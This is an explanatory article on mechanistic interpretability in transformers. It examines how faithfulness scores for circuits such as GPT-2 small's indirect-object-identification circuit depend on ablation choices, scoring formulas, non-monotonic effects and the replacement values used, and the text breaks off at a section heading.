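# Non-monotonic ablation effects and the reliability of circuit faithfulness metrics

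## Circuits, ablation and the expectation that effects are monotonic

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, has a chapter on finding and verifying circuits. Much of the evidence for a circuit comes from ablation. A researcher runs the network, replaces some of its activations (the numbers that components pass to one another) so that they no longer carry their normal information, and checks whether the behaviour persists. The result is usually a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full network when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

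People tend to read such scores expecting that removing more components will do more damage and keeping more will preserve more performance. Such an effect is monotonic, meaning that it never reverses direction. Papers seldom state this expectation explicitly, though Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) come close in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, where they write that "deleting important subcomponents for some task should damage task performance" and that deleting unimportant ones should preserve it.

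### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a long vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel. The stream starts as a representation of the token. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both take the stream as input and add their output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and every output so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for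 each possible next token.

Since each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, one can draw the model as a graph in which every component connects to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that most circuit papers use at some point, has twelve layers with twelve heads and one MLP each, which makes 156 components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. This is the exact total if each head has three separate inputs (two determine where the head looks, the third what it copies) and the starting vector and final logits count as end points. An experimenter can ablate a whole component, which sends the replacement output to everything downstream, or a single connection, which sends it to only one receiver.

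The architecture doesn't require all contributions to the residual stream to point the same way, so a component can remove what earlier layers added by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this.

### Indirect object identification

The standard example, which is also the running example here, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies indirect object identification (IOI). In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". The paper measures this behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replace its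 output with its average over corrupted prompts, which use the same sentence templates but three unrelated names, so no name is the right answer.

Their circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Three classes of mostly earlier heads detect the repetition of "John". A fourth, the S-inhibition heads, passes this information to later heads and steers them away from "John". The remaining three classes act near the output and matter most for ablation.

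The three name-mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The negative name-mover heads are 10.7 and 11.10 (layer.head). They attend to names in the same way as the name-mover heads but lower the logit of whatever they attend to. This makes them opposing components, which reduce the logit of the model's own answer in normal operation. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging keeps the model from incurring large losses on confident mistakes in training.

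Wang and colleagues found the eight backup name-mover heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once to make sure they had not missed any copies of these heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, an effect researchers call self-repair. Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers and the others behave in various ways. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their cut-off for including heads in this class was arbitrary.

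### Two tests and three criteria

To compare the tests, let M be the set of all components open to ablation and C the circuit. For any subset S of M, let v(S) be the average logit difference when the components in S run normally and the rest of M are ablated. Apart from some initial investigations, Wang and colleagues leave the MLPs intact, so their M contains only heads, each at a particular token position. Then v(M) is the intact model's average logit difference, 3.56, and v(∅), with all of M ablated, is the empty-circuit score.

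The keep-only test ablates the complement, meaning everything outside the circuit, and compares v(C) with v(M). It tests sufficiency. The removal test ablates the circuit in an otherwise intact model and checks whether v(M∖C) has collapsed towards v(∅). It tests necessity. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, put the two on a common scale:

- keep-only score = (v(C) − v(∅)) / (v(M) − v(∅))
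- removal score = (v(M) − v(M∖C)) / (v(M) − v(∅))

Both equal 1 in the ideal case, but otherwise they can differ, because one is computed from v(C) and the other from v(M∖C).

Wang and colleagues set a circuit three criteria, which go beyond either test:

- Faithfulness: |v(M) − v(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |v(C∖K) − v(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every component c in C there is some subset K of C∖{c} for which |v(C∖K) − v(C∖(K ∪ {c}))| is large.

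Faithfulness is the keep-only test, and the IOI circuit passes it, retaining 87% of the model's logit difference. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same ablation. Suppose a model has two parallel routes to the answer, either of which suffices, and the circuit contains only one. The circuit is faithful but incomplete, because removing that route from both makes the circuit fail while the model still works. Minimality requires every component of the circuit to matter in at least one setting. The clause about K covers components like the backups, whose removal might have no visible effect while the name movers are still running.

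The IOI circuit passed on minimality, because every head in it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some setting. Its results on completeness were mixed. A full check is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for bad cases found sets K with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect.

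All three criteria use absolute differences, so a head that pushes the logit difference down can belong to a circuit just as well as one that pushes it up. The definitions don't require v to be monotonic, but the methods researchers use to find and compare circuits rely on monotonicity.

### What monotonicity means

The function v is monotonic if v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S is a subset of T. Equivalently, restoring one more component never lowers the logit difference, whichever other components are running. If v were monotonic, v(C) and v(M∖C) would both lie between v(∅) and v(M), so both scores above would fall between 0% and 100%, and a keep-only score of 110% would be impossible.

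Monotonicity does not hold exactly even in the running example, where the logit difference went up when Wang and colleagues replaced the direct contribution of head 10.7 or 11.10 to the output. At best, it holds for most components most of the time. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends replacing activations by their mean on roughly these grounds, arguing that pushing a model away from plausible activations should hurt performance much more often than it helps. The paper adds a removal test as a further check.

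Backups, however, do not violate monotonicity. If two routes each suffice, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, and then restoring the other changes nothing, so the function rises and stays flat. The 5% result shows that components interact strongly, which is a separate problem from effects changing direction, though the two often occur together.

The function v also depends on the prompts, the measure of behaviour and the replacement value, so it can be monotonic under one choice of these and not under another.

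### Where research practice relies on it

The most common way to build a circuit is to score components one at a time and keep the best. *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), describes the usual approach as keeping every component whose causal importance exceeds a threshold. The score typically reflects the effect of ablating one component in an intact model, v(M) − v(M∖{i}), but the circuit runs that component with most of the model switched off. For the ranking to carry over, a component's effect must at least keep its sign between the two contexts, and should also keep roughly its size. Monotonicity would guarantee only the sign. Among the IOI heads, effect sizes change enough with context to reverse a ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the backup name movers outrank the name movers, 0.74 to 0.14, when each group is scored in the ordinary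 way. When they held randomly chosen later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Hanna and colleagues rank connections by the absolute value of their scores, because ranking by signed value would give a better-performing circuit but discard components that matter through their negative effect. An opposing component can therefore enter the circuit at any point, and v may then drop. The drop need not make the circuit worse, since it brings the circuit closer to the full model if v had overshot the full model's value. Once v stops being monotonic, a circuit that performs better may not match the model better, and Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for both properties.

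Greedy pruning relies on monotonicity more directly. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. It ablates each connection in turn, measures how much further this moves the output distribution from the full model's, and deletes the connection if the increase is below a threshold τ. Raising τ gives smaller circuits that deviate more from the model. Because ACDC never reconsiders a deletion, its result can depend on the order in which it visits connections, as happened in one of the paper's experiments. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC optimise the logit difference instead, it failed to recover the negative name movers. Deleting such a head does not lower the logit difference, so the algorithm treats the head as unnecessary.

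Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a pass-or-fail test of faithfulness monotonic if a circuit that passes still passes after any enlargement. They prove that under such a test, greedy pruning ends at a circuit with no smaller passing circuit inside it. To see why, suppose pruning stopped at C while a smaller circuit D inside C also passed, and let i be a component in C but not in D. When the procedure reached i, the remaining set still contained all of C. Removing i would leave a set that still contained D, which would pass by monotonicity. The procedure would therefore have deleted i, so i could not be in C.

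The guarantee does not hold without monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network that combines its parts by XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One part supplies the right answer, x₂, and two others each supply the same irrelevant bit, x₁. The output is correct when all three parts are present because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Deleting one copy makes the output wrong, and deleting both makes it right again. A search that deletes one part at a time therefore stops at three parts, although one would be enough. XOR is an extreme case, and the example shows only that the proof needs the assumption of monotonicity. How often real models violate that assumption is an empirical question.

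Researchers also often report the smallest circuit that reaches some target. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the connections and recover at least 85% of performance, and they expect larger circuits to be more faithful in general. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares two models by the first number of connections at which each reaches 85%, 90% or 95%. *Failure by Interference* (2025) counts heads separately at each token position and reports that GPT-2 small reaches about 0.9 on bracket matching with only the top-ranked head in the two-bracket version, but needs the top 1,264 in the three-bracket version.

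A figure of this kind describes the model well if the curve crosses the target once and stays above it. If the curve falls back below the target and recovers, it crosses more than once, and a binary search may return any of the crossings. A search over a coarse grid of sizes can miss the dip.

### Three ways it can fail

In its most general form, monotonicity fails when there are sets of components S and T, with S inside T, for which v(S) is greater than v(T). Opposing components are the obvious source. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, on one kind of label, ablating the late heads left out of the circuit raised the model's margin for the right answer by 0.40 in one band of layers and 0.35 in another. The paper likens these heads to brakes. Nobody can check every pair of sets, because 144 heads already form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets.

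A failure over circuit size is a dip in the curve of score against the number of components kept. If the circuits come from one ranking, each contains the one before, so a dip in v beyond sampling noise proves a failure over sets. A curve that rises smoothly does not rule out such a failure, because a curve over 144 heads covers only 145 of the possible sets. If the circuits are not nested, the larger one may score lower even where v is monotonic. This can happen with two ACDC runs at different thresholds, which can keep different connections because each decision depends on earlier deletions.

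Monotonicity can also fail as the strength of a single ablation changes, even though the set of ablated components stays the same. An experimenter can ablate an activation partially by setting it to (1 − λ) times its clean value plus λ times its corrupted value, where λ is the dose. The function v is defined only for λ = 0 (intact) and λ = 1 (ablated), so it can be monotonic over sets while the behaviour rises and falls at doses in between. Some fast methods estimate the effect of an ablation from the slope at λ = 0, and their accuracy depends on how the behaviour changes with the dose. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) plotted this curve for one connection on a Python documentation completion task. Corrupting the connection slightly raised the logit difference, but the curve flattened as the dose increased, so the initial slope overstated the rise.

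## Computing a faithfulness score and how far it moves with the set-up

The researcher has to turn the few raw measurements from a keep-only test into a score. Let m be the chosen measure of behaviour. When m is the average logit difference, m(M), m(C) and m(∅) are the same as v(M), v(C) and v(∅) from earlier.

The simplest score is the ratio m(C)/m(M), which Miller and colleagues call the logit difference recovered when m is the logit difference. Wang and colleagues' 87% for the IOI circuit is this ratio, since the circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56. The other common score is the keep-only score defined earlier, which subtracts m(∅) from both m(C) and m(M) before dividing.

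Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 2.8 for the circuit and 1.0 for the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated. The plain ratio is 2.8/3.5, or 80%. The subtracted score first takes the empty circuit's 1.0 away from both numbers, which gives 1.8/2.5, or 72%. Mueller and colleagues prefer the subtracted score because 0 always means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the empty circuit, and 1 always means that it matches the full model.

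How much the subtraction matters depends on the task. Hanna and colleagues list GPT-2 small's clean and corrupted scores for each of their tasks. On IOI these are 3.80 and 0.03, so the two formulas nearly agree. On a task where the model completes "Tirana, the capital of" with a country, they are 6.12 and −6.72, because the corrupted prompt names another capital and the ablated model then gives that capital's country the higher logit. A circuit that gave the two countries equal logits would score 0% on the plain ratio and 52% after subtraction. On their gender-bias task, which measures whether the model continues "The nurse said that" with the stereotyped pronoun, the scores are 0.88 and −3.22, so a circuit could reach the usual 85% target after subtraction with only 30% of the model's logit difference.

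The empty-circuit score can also vary within one task. For IOI, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a score of −3.55 when every head is corrupted, the negative of the full model's 3.55. One would expect this if the corrupted prompts swap the roles of the two names. Hanna and colleagues instead introduce a third name, which leaves the original two about equally likely. The 2024 paper also reports a logit difference of 4.11 for the circuit of Wang and colleagues. This gives a faithfulness of 116% on the plain ratio and 108% after subtracting the empty-circuit score, compared with the circuit's published score of 87%.

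### Scores above 100% and below zero

Neither formula has an upper or lower limit. A score above 100% means the circuit has a larger logit difference than the full model, often because the circuit leaves out components that reduce it. If the aim is to match the model, 110% is as far off as 90%.

On the plain ratio, a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, whereas after subtraction it means that the circuit does worse than the model with everything ablated. On the capital–country task, a circuit with a logit difference of −3 would score −49% on the plain ratio and +29% after subtraction.

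Large overshoots do occur. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong first parse. The same procedure produced a circuit with a score of 3.48 for one type of sentence and another with a score of 0.20 for a closely related type. The selection rule kept components with strong effects in either direction, so including opposing components does not by itself prevent an overshoot. Neither circuit reproduces the model's behavior, so 3.48 is not a better result than 0.20.

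### Choosing what to measure

The logit difference compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so the score could stay at 100% even if ablation made a third token the model's top prediction. The logit difference works best when a task has one right answer and one obvious wrong one. Some tasks have many right answers, such as completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any number above 41 is right. For these, Hanna and colleagues use the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. They avoid this measure on single-answer tasks because earlier work found that it can hide components that push the measure down.

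Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole output distribution. If p(t) is the full model's probability for token t and q(t) is the circuit's, the divergence is

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), summed over all tokens t.

KL divergence, D, is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the full model D is zero by definition, so the plain ratio would divide by zero, and the subtracted score becomes 1 − D(C)/D(∅). This score cannot exceed 100%, because a circuit that is more confident than the model in the right answer diverges from it, as a less confident one does. KL divergence therefore measures how closely the circuit matches the model, not which of them performs better. It also counts changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the task.

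Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, got infinite KL divergences on one small model because rounding had set some token probabilities to exactly zero. Their experiments with KL divergence otherwise led to the same conclusions as those with logit or probability differences.

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer gets a higher logit than the incorrect one, regardless of how much higher. A circuit that cut every logit difference from 3.5 to 0.1 would keep an accuracy of 100% while recovering 3% of the logit difference. Accuracy can therefore show whether the circuit still does the task, but not whether it does the task as strongly as the model.

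The measure also affects which circuit a researcher finds. On IOI, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built from exact patching effects with circuits built from fast approximations of those effects. The exact ones quickly passed a score of 0.8, while the approximate ones levelled off at 0.6. This gap appeared when the approximation ranked connections by their effect on the logit difference, but not when it used KL divergence. Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference, but concede that "no choice of m is perfect" and that the measure helps define the task.

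### Six choices in the ablation

The formula and the measure do not specify the ablation, which Miller and colleagues describe by six choices. The table lists the options for each choice and the combinations used for the original IOI score and the ACDC algorithm.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLPs, separate inputs of each head, neurons, learned features | heads | heads and MLPs |
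| Component type | node, edge, path | node | edge |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, resampled, noise | mean | resampled |
| Token positions | all, or those the circuit specifies | specified | all |
| Direction | destroy the clean signal, or restore it | destroy | destroy |
| Set | circuit or complement | complement | complement |

A node is a whole component, and an edge is a connection between two components. A path is a complete route from input to output. Testing paths is the most specific option but often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A resampled value is the same component's activation on another prompt, usually a corrupted one.

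The last two choices combine into four tests. Two of them, the removal and keep-only tests, run the clean prompt. The other two run the corrupted prompt and insert clean activations either into the circuit, which should restore the behaviour, or into the complement, which should not.

Miller and colleagues point out that restoring the circuit is a more lenient test than the keep-only test, though both are meant to show whether the circuit is enough. Once a circuit component has its clean activation back, that activation can affect everything downstream, including components outside the circuit. By contrast, ablating every edge outside the circuit confines the clean signal to the circuit's own connections.

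Miller and colleagues classified the methods of seven earlier studies in this way, and no two studies made the same six choices. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, even when they are all called faithfulness.

### Re-testing the IOI circuit

To see how much these choices matter, Miller and colleagues kept the published IOI circuit and varied the test. The original score of 87% comes from the settings in the table, with means computed over about seven corrupted prompts per sentence template.

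Switching from ablating nodes to ablating edges gave substantially higher scores, which is surprising. Ablating every node outside the circuit leaves all connections between the circuit's heads intact, including those the circuit excludes. The edge test cuts these excluded connections too. If both tests treat the MLPs alike, the edge test removes strictly more, so it could not score higher if effects were monotonic.

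Ablating with resampled values instead of mean values lowered the scores. The drop was statistically significant for nodes (p = 10⁻⁵) but not for edges. Ablating at every token position, without distinguishing the positions the circuit specifies, also gave consistently lower scores.

The set of corrupted prompts used to compute the mean also affects the score, which rose steadily as the set grew. Papers tend to treat this choice as an implementation detail, so it is easy to overlook.

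The circuit's score depended systematically on prompt format. The IOI prompts come in two orders. In the Mary and John example, the right answer is the first name mentioned, a pattern called ABBA. Swapping the first two names gives BABA. The circuit scored higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, a difference that a score for an even mixture of the two doesn't show. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same ordering for automatically discovered IOI circuits that keep 5% of the edges. The circuit found on ABBA prompts scored −0.12 on ABBA and 0.20 on BABA, so it did worse on the format it was found on. The circuit found on BABA prompts scored −0.25 on ABBA and 0.12 on BABA.

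The most awkward result comes from testing edges at the specified positions, where the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues regard this test as the closest match to what Wang and colleagues claimed. They argue that scores above 100% or below zero would have made Wang and colleagues less confident and might have led them to a different set of edges. That is plausible, but the median is not directly comparable with the 87%, because it summarises percentages computed separately for each prompt and the 87% does not.

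### Averaging over prompts

Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%.

The ratio of means is a weighted average of the same per-prompt percentages, with each prompt weighted by the model's own logit difference. The prompt with a logit difference of 0.1 therefore has little effect on the score, whereas the mean of ratios weights both prompts equally. However, the ratio of means can hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In this example, the circuit is 1.0 too low on one prompt and 0.4 too high on the other. The average size of the error is 34% of the model's mean logit difference, but the score is 85%, a shortfall of only 15%.

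Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues used the mean of ratios instead, the percentages were substantially higher. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with an interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the scores) of up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that the average may partly result from very high and very low scores balancing out.

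Wu and colleagues think this kind of variation is largely benign. They studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb, and measured how far the faithfulness score was from 1. They found a separate circuit for each prompt to rule out variation caused by a shared circuit suiting some prompts better than others. Even so, within one template the distance was near 0 for most prompts but about 20 for one.

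The largest distances occurred where the full model's own effect was close to zero, because the formula divides by that effect. The raw gap between circuit and model, by contrast, tended to be larger on prompts with strong effects. Wu and colleagues saw these trends on three tasks in two small models. They suggest that prompts with weak effects score worse because importance is spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it.

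This explains the huge outliers convincingly. It is less clear whether it also explains the spread within the interquartile range, which excludes the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters of prompts. Reporting the raw gap on each prompt alongside the percentage would help show whether a score reflects a poor circuit or a small denominator.

### Two other circuits

Miller and colleagues repeated the exercise on the Docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak described in 2023. The circuit is from a four-layer attention-only model that completes a Python function's docstring by naming the next argument. Heimersheim and Janiak originally tested the circuit by ablating nodes outside it with resampled values, ignoring token positions, and measuring the share of prompts on which the correct argument had the highest logit.

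When edges were ablated instead of nodes, the score depended heavily on the replacement value, and mean ablation scored much higher than resampling. Miller and colleagues remark that Heimersheim and Janiak would have trusted their circuit less if they had tested edges with resampled values, and perhaps more if they had used means. Distinguishing token positions lowered the scores for both nodes and edges, whereas on IOI it had raised them. The low scores suggest that the Docstring circuit's heads contribute significantly at positions the published circuit leaves out. As with IOI, the results, here measured by the probability of the right answer, varied a good deal between prompts.

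A third case, in which the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, shows that the replacement value can set the floor of a score. Mean-ablating the whole model gives an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Using resampled values instead gives 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the ablated model answers with that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation, since the researchers who found the circuit only wanted to find where recall happens.

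### Which choices the claim settles

A precise claim removes some of this freedom. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of edges, the test should ablate edges, and if the description includes token positions, the test should respect them. Miller and colleagues state both rules. By the same reasoning, the test should have the same granularity as the circuit, and the choice of direction and set should depend on whether the claim is about sufficiency or necessity.

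By this standard, the published 87% supports a weaker claim than the one Wang and colleagues made, namely that these heads, at these positions, are nearly enough to produce the logit difference. The node test does not show whether the listed connections between those heads are enough, because it leaves the other connections between them active.

The structure of a circuit does not determine the replacement value, the prompts, the measure or the way of averaging, so the experimenter has to choose them. Miller and colleagues argue that these choices partly define the task. Under zero ablation, for example, the IOI circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while under mean ablation it need not. They also use tiny transformers whose correct circuit is known to show that the right set of edges changes with the replacement value. Mueller and colleagues add that if the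 corrupted prompt swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

Different faithfulness scores need not contradict each other, since they may measure different properties of the same components. But a researcher who tries several set-ups and reports the best score has not measured the circuit, and readers can only tell whether this happened if the paper states every choice.

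### Scores integrated over circuit size

The score also depends on how many components the circuit may contain. Comparing circuits of equal size does not fully solve this, because a score can still favour the circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) calls this error misranking. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues instead score a discovery method across many circuit sizes at once.

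The method ranks the edges, and the benchmark builds circuits from the ranking at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It computes the subtracted score f at each size and summarises the curve by two areas, where k is the fraction of edges kept:

- integrated circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f dk
- integrated circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what hurts its performance. Both scores count a whole component as all of its outgoing edges. This puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage, because each component uses up so much of the size limit.

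Because k is on a linear axis, large circuits dominate both areas. The benchmark estimates each area by joining the points with straight lines, which gives the circuit with half the edges 40% of the weight. The circuits with 1% and 2% of the edges, the sizes that Hanna and colleagues aim for, get less than 3% between them. If every circuit short of the full model recovered nothing, the CMD would be 0.75, and random rankings get between 0.68 and 0.75. The best methods on IOI in GPT-2 small get about 0.02. But a method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 1% of the edges and matched the model perfectly at every larger size would get about 0.014, so a low CMD is weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits.

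The shape of the curve depends on how the method's importance scores become a ranking. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that the benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. With signed ranking, the edges that raise the logit difference enter first and those that lower it enter last, so the curve can climb far above 1. It must return to 1 once every edge is included, which means that a CPR above 1 proves the curve is non-monotonic.

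Such values are common. Using the benchmark's own selection procedure, Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR on IOI of 2.5 for GPT-2 small and 5.6 for Google's Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over circuit sizes, these circuits produce several times the full model's effect. Ranking the same importance scores by absolute value gives CMDs of 0.03 and 0.07, so those circuits stay close to the model at most sizes.

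Absolute ranking includes edges of both signs early, as Hanna and colleagues intended, but it can include too many negative ones and make small circuits worse than the empty circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* reports IOI scores of −0.97 for a single edge and −1.08 for 32 edges. The score became positive only at 128 edges, and the paper suggests absolute ranking as the likely cause of the negative scores.

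Nikankin and colleagues tried a compromise: they filled a fixed share of the circuit with the strongest positive edges and chose the rest by absolute score. On validation prompts, this lowered the CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small from 0.041 to 0.022, but raised it for Gemma-2 on a set of science questions from 0.042 to 0.055. The best share differs between models and tasks, so it has to be tuned each time.

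They also found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign between resamples of the IOI data. Filtering out such edges improved the CPR from 2.93 to 3.19 but worsened the CMD from 0.041 to 0.097, so anyone who claims that a method finds "more faithful" circuits has to specify which score they are using.

### The size of a circuit depends on the threshold

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026) shows that when researchers report the smallest circuit that reaches a target score, the result can depend heavily on the target. The study trained two copies of GPT-2 small further, one normally and the other on both normal inputs and inputs that an attack had perturbed to raise its loss. Both solved IOI with over 99% accuracy. The table gives the smallest number of edges, from a coarse grid of sizes, at which each model's circuit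 reached the target.

| Target score | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% the normally trained model has the smaller circuit, but at 90% its circuit is four times as large as the adversarially trained model's. The paper does not count anything below 85% as a circuit, so by its own standard the first row compares two partial subgraphs. All four adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks had smaller circuits than the normal model at 90% and 95%, and the same pattern held in a pair trained on different text. The reversal at 70% is less consistent. One of the four tied with the normal model there, and in the pair trained on different text the adversarially trained model already had the smaller circuit at 70%.

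The fourfold gap in circuit size at 90% reflects a small difference in score. With 1,000 edges, the normal model scores 0.87 and the other model scores 0.91. The normal model's curve is almost flat from there, reaching 0.89 at 2,000 edges and 0.90 at 4,000. Where a curve is flat, a small change in the score or the target can greatly change the reported size.

The area under the curve does not settle which model is simpler either, because the ranking depends on the scale of the size axis. The paper uses a logarithmic axis, which gives small circuits much more weight, and reports areas of 0.87 for the normal model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. On a linear axis like the benchmark's, the same curves have areas of about 0.94 and 0.96, so the adversarially trained model scores slightly higher.

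Faithfulness can also fall as edges are added. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges, falls to 0.92 at 4,000 and recovers to 0.98 at 8,000. Wu and colleagues propose a stricter convention for curves like this, which scores each circuit size by the worst result at that size or any larger one. By that rule the adversarially trained model needs 8,000 edges to reach 95%, against 16,000 for the normal model, so its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold. The effect is larger on the year-completion task, where the normal model first passes 90% at 256 edges, but drops to 0.87 at 4,000 and stays above 90% only from 8,000 onwards.

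## Choosing what replaces a removed activation

An experimenter has to replace an ablated activation with something, because a transformer has no value that means "absent". Later components process the replacement as an ordinary input, whether it is zeros, an average or an activation from another prompt, and any of these can carry information of its own.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current prompt that the component normally supplies. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the replacement value. This information may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may contradict information from other components, creating a combination that never occurred in training.

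Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, in which one component carries all the information that distinguishes them. The intact model gives the right label a probability of 1. The component's importance is meant to be measured by the KL divergence from this normal output when the component is ablated. If the information is missing, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

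Li and Janson call an ablation "total" if the replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt, and "partial" if it can still depend on the prompt.

### What each value deletes, keeps and adds

Setting an activation to zero deletes everything in it, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary point. If a head's output always contains a large fixed vector, the later layers learned to work with that vector present, and removing it can disrupt them even if it carried no information about the prompt. Zero would be a natural neutral value in a model trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training. But Li and Janson point out that retraining a model with dropout produces a different model, which probably spreads each computation over more components and so makes circuits harder to isolate.

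Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of selected tokens, where the residual stream starts, and its effects spread through the model. The sum still contains the original embedding, so the ablation is only partial, and how much information survives depends on the scale of the noise. Miller and colleagues class both noise and zeros as replacements that can push a model far from its usual activations.

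Mean ablation removes what varies between prompts and keeps what they have in common, so the choice of prompts determines what is kept. A mean over IOI prompts preserves the fact that a name should come next, whereas a mean over general text mostly would not. Taking a separate mean for each token position also preserves information about position, which a single pooled mean would remove. However, separate means can leak information about individual prompts. IOI prompts differ in length, so at the final position of the longest prompt, the mean is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the late positions.

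A mean can also be a value that the component never produces. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and the next layer uses only the square of that output. The square is always 1, so the component gives the model no information about the prompt. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, which changes the square to 0, so the model appears damaged.

Resampling does no damage in that example because every resampled value is a real output of the component. It keeps and deletes the same kinds of information as a mean over the same prompts. But a resampled value contains all the specific information that the component outputs for another prompt, which caused the problem in the classifier.

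Counterfactual ablation also takes the value from another prompt, but one built to match the current prompt in everything except what the task depends on. For IOI, Li and Janson follow Wang and colleagues and change only the names. The inserted activation therefore conflicts less with what the rest of the model computes about the sentence. However, the replacement depends on the current prompt, so it may supply useful information. Researchers also have to design prompt pairs for each task, usually matched token by token, which may be impossible for broad behaviours. The design determines what false information the replacement adds. Swapping the two names supplies the wrong answer, while using unrelated names supports neither of the original two.

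### The constant that does the least damage

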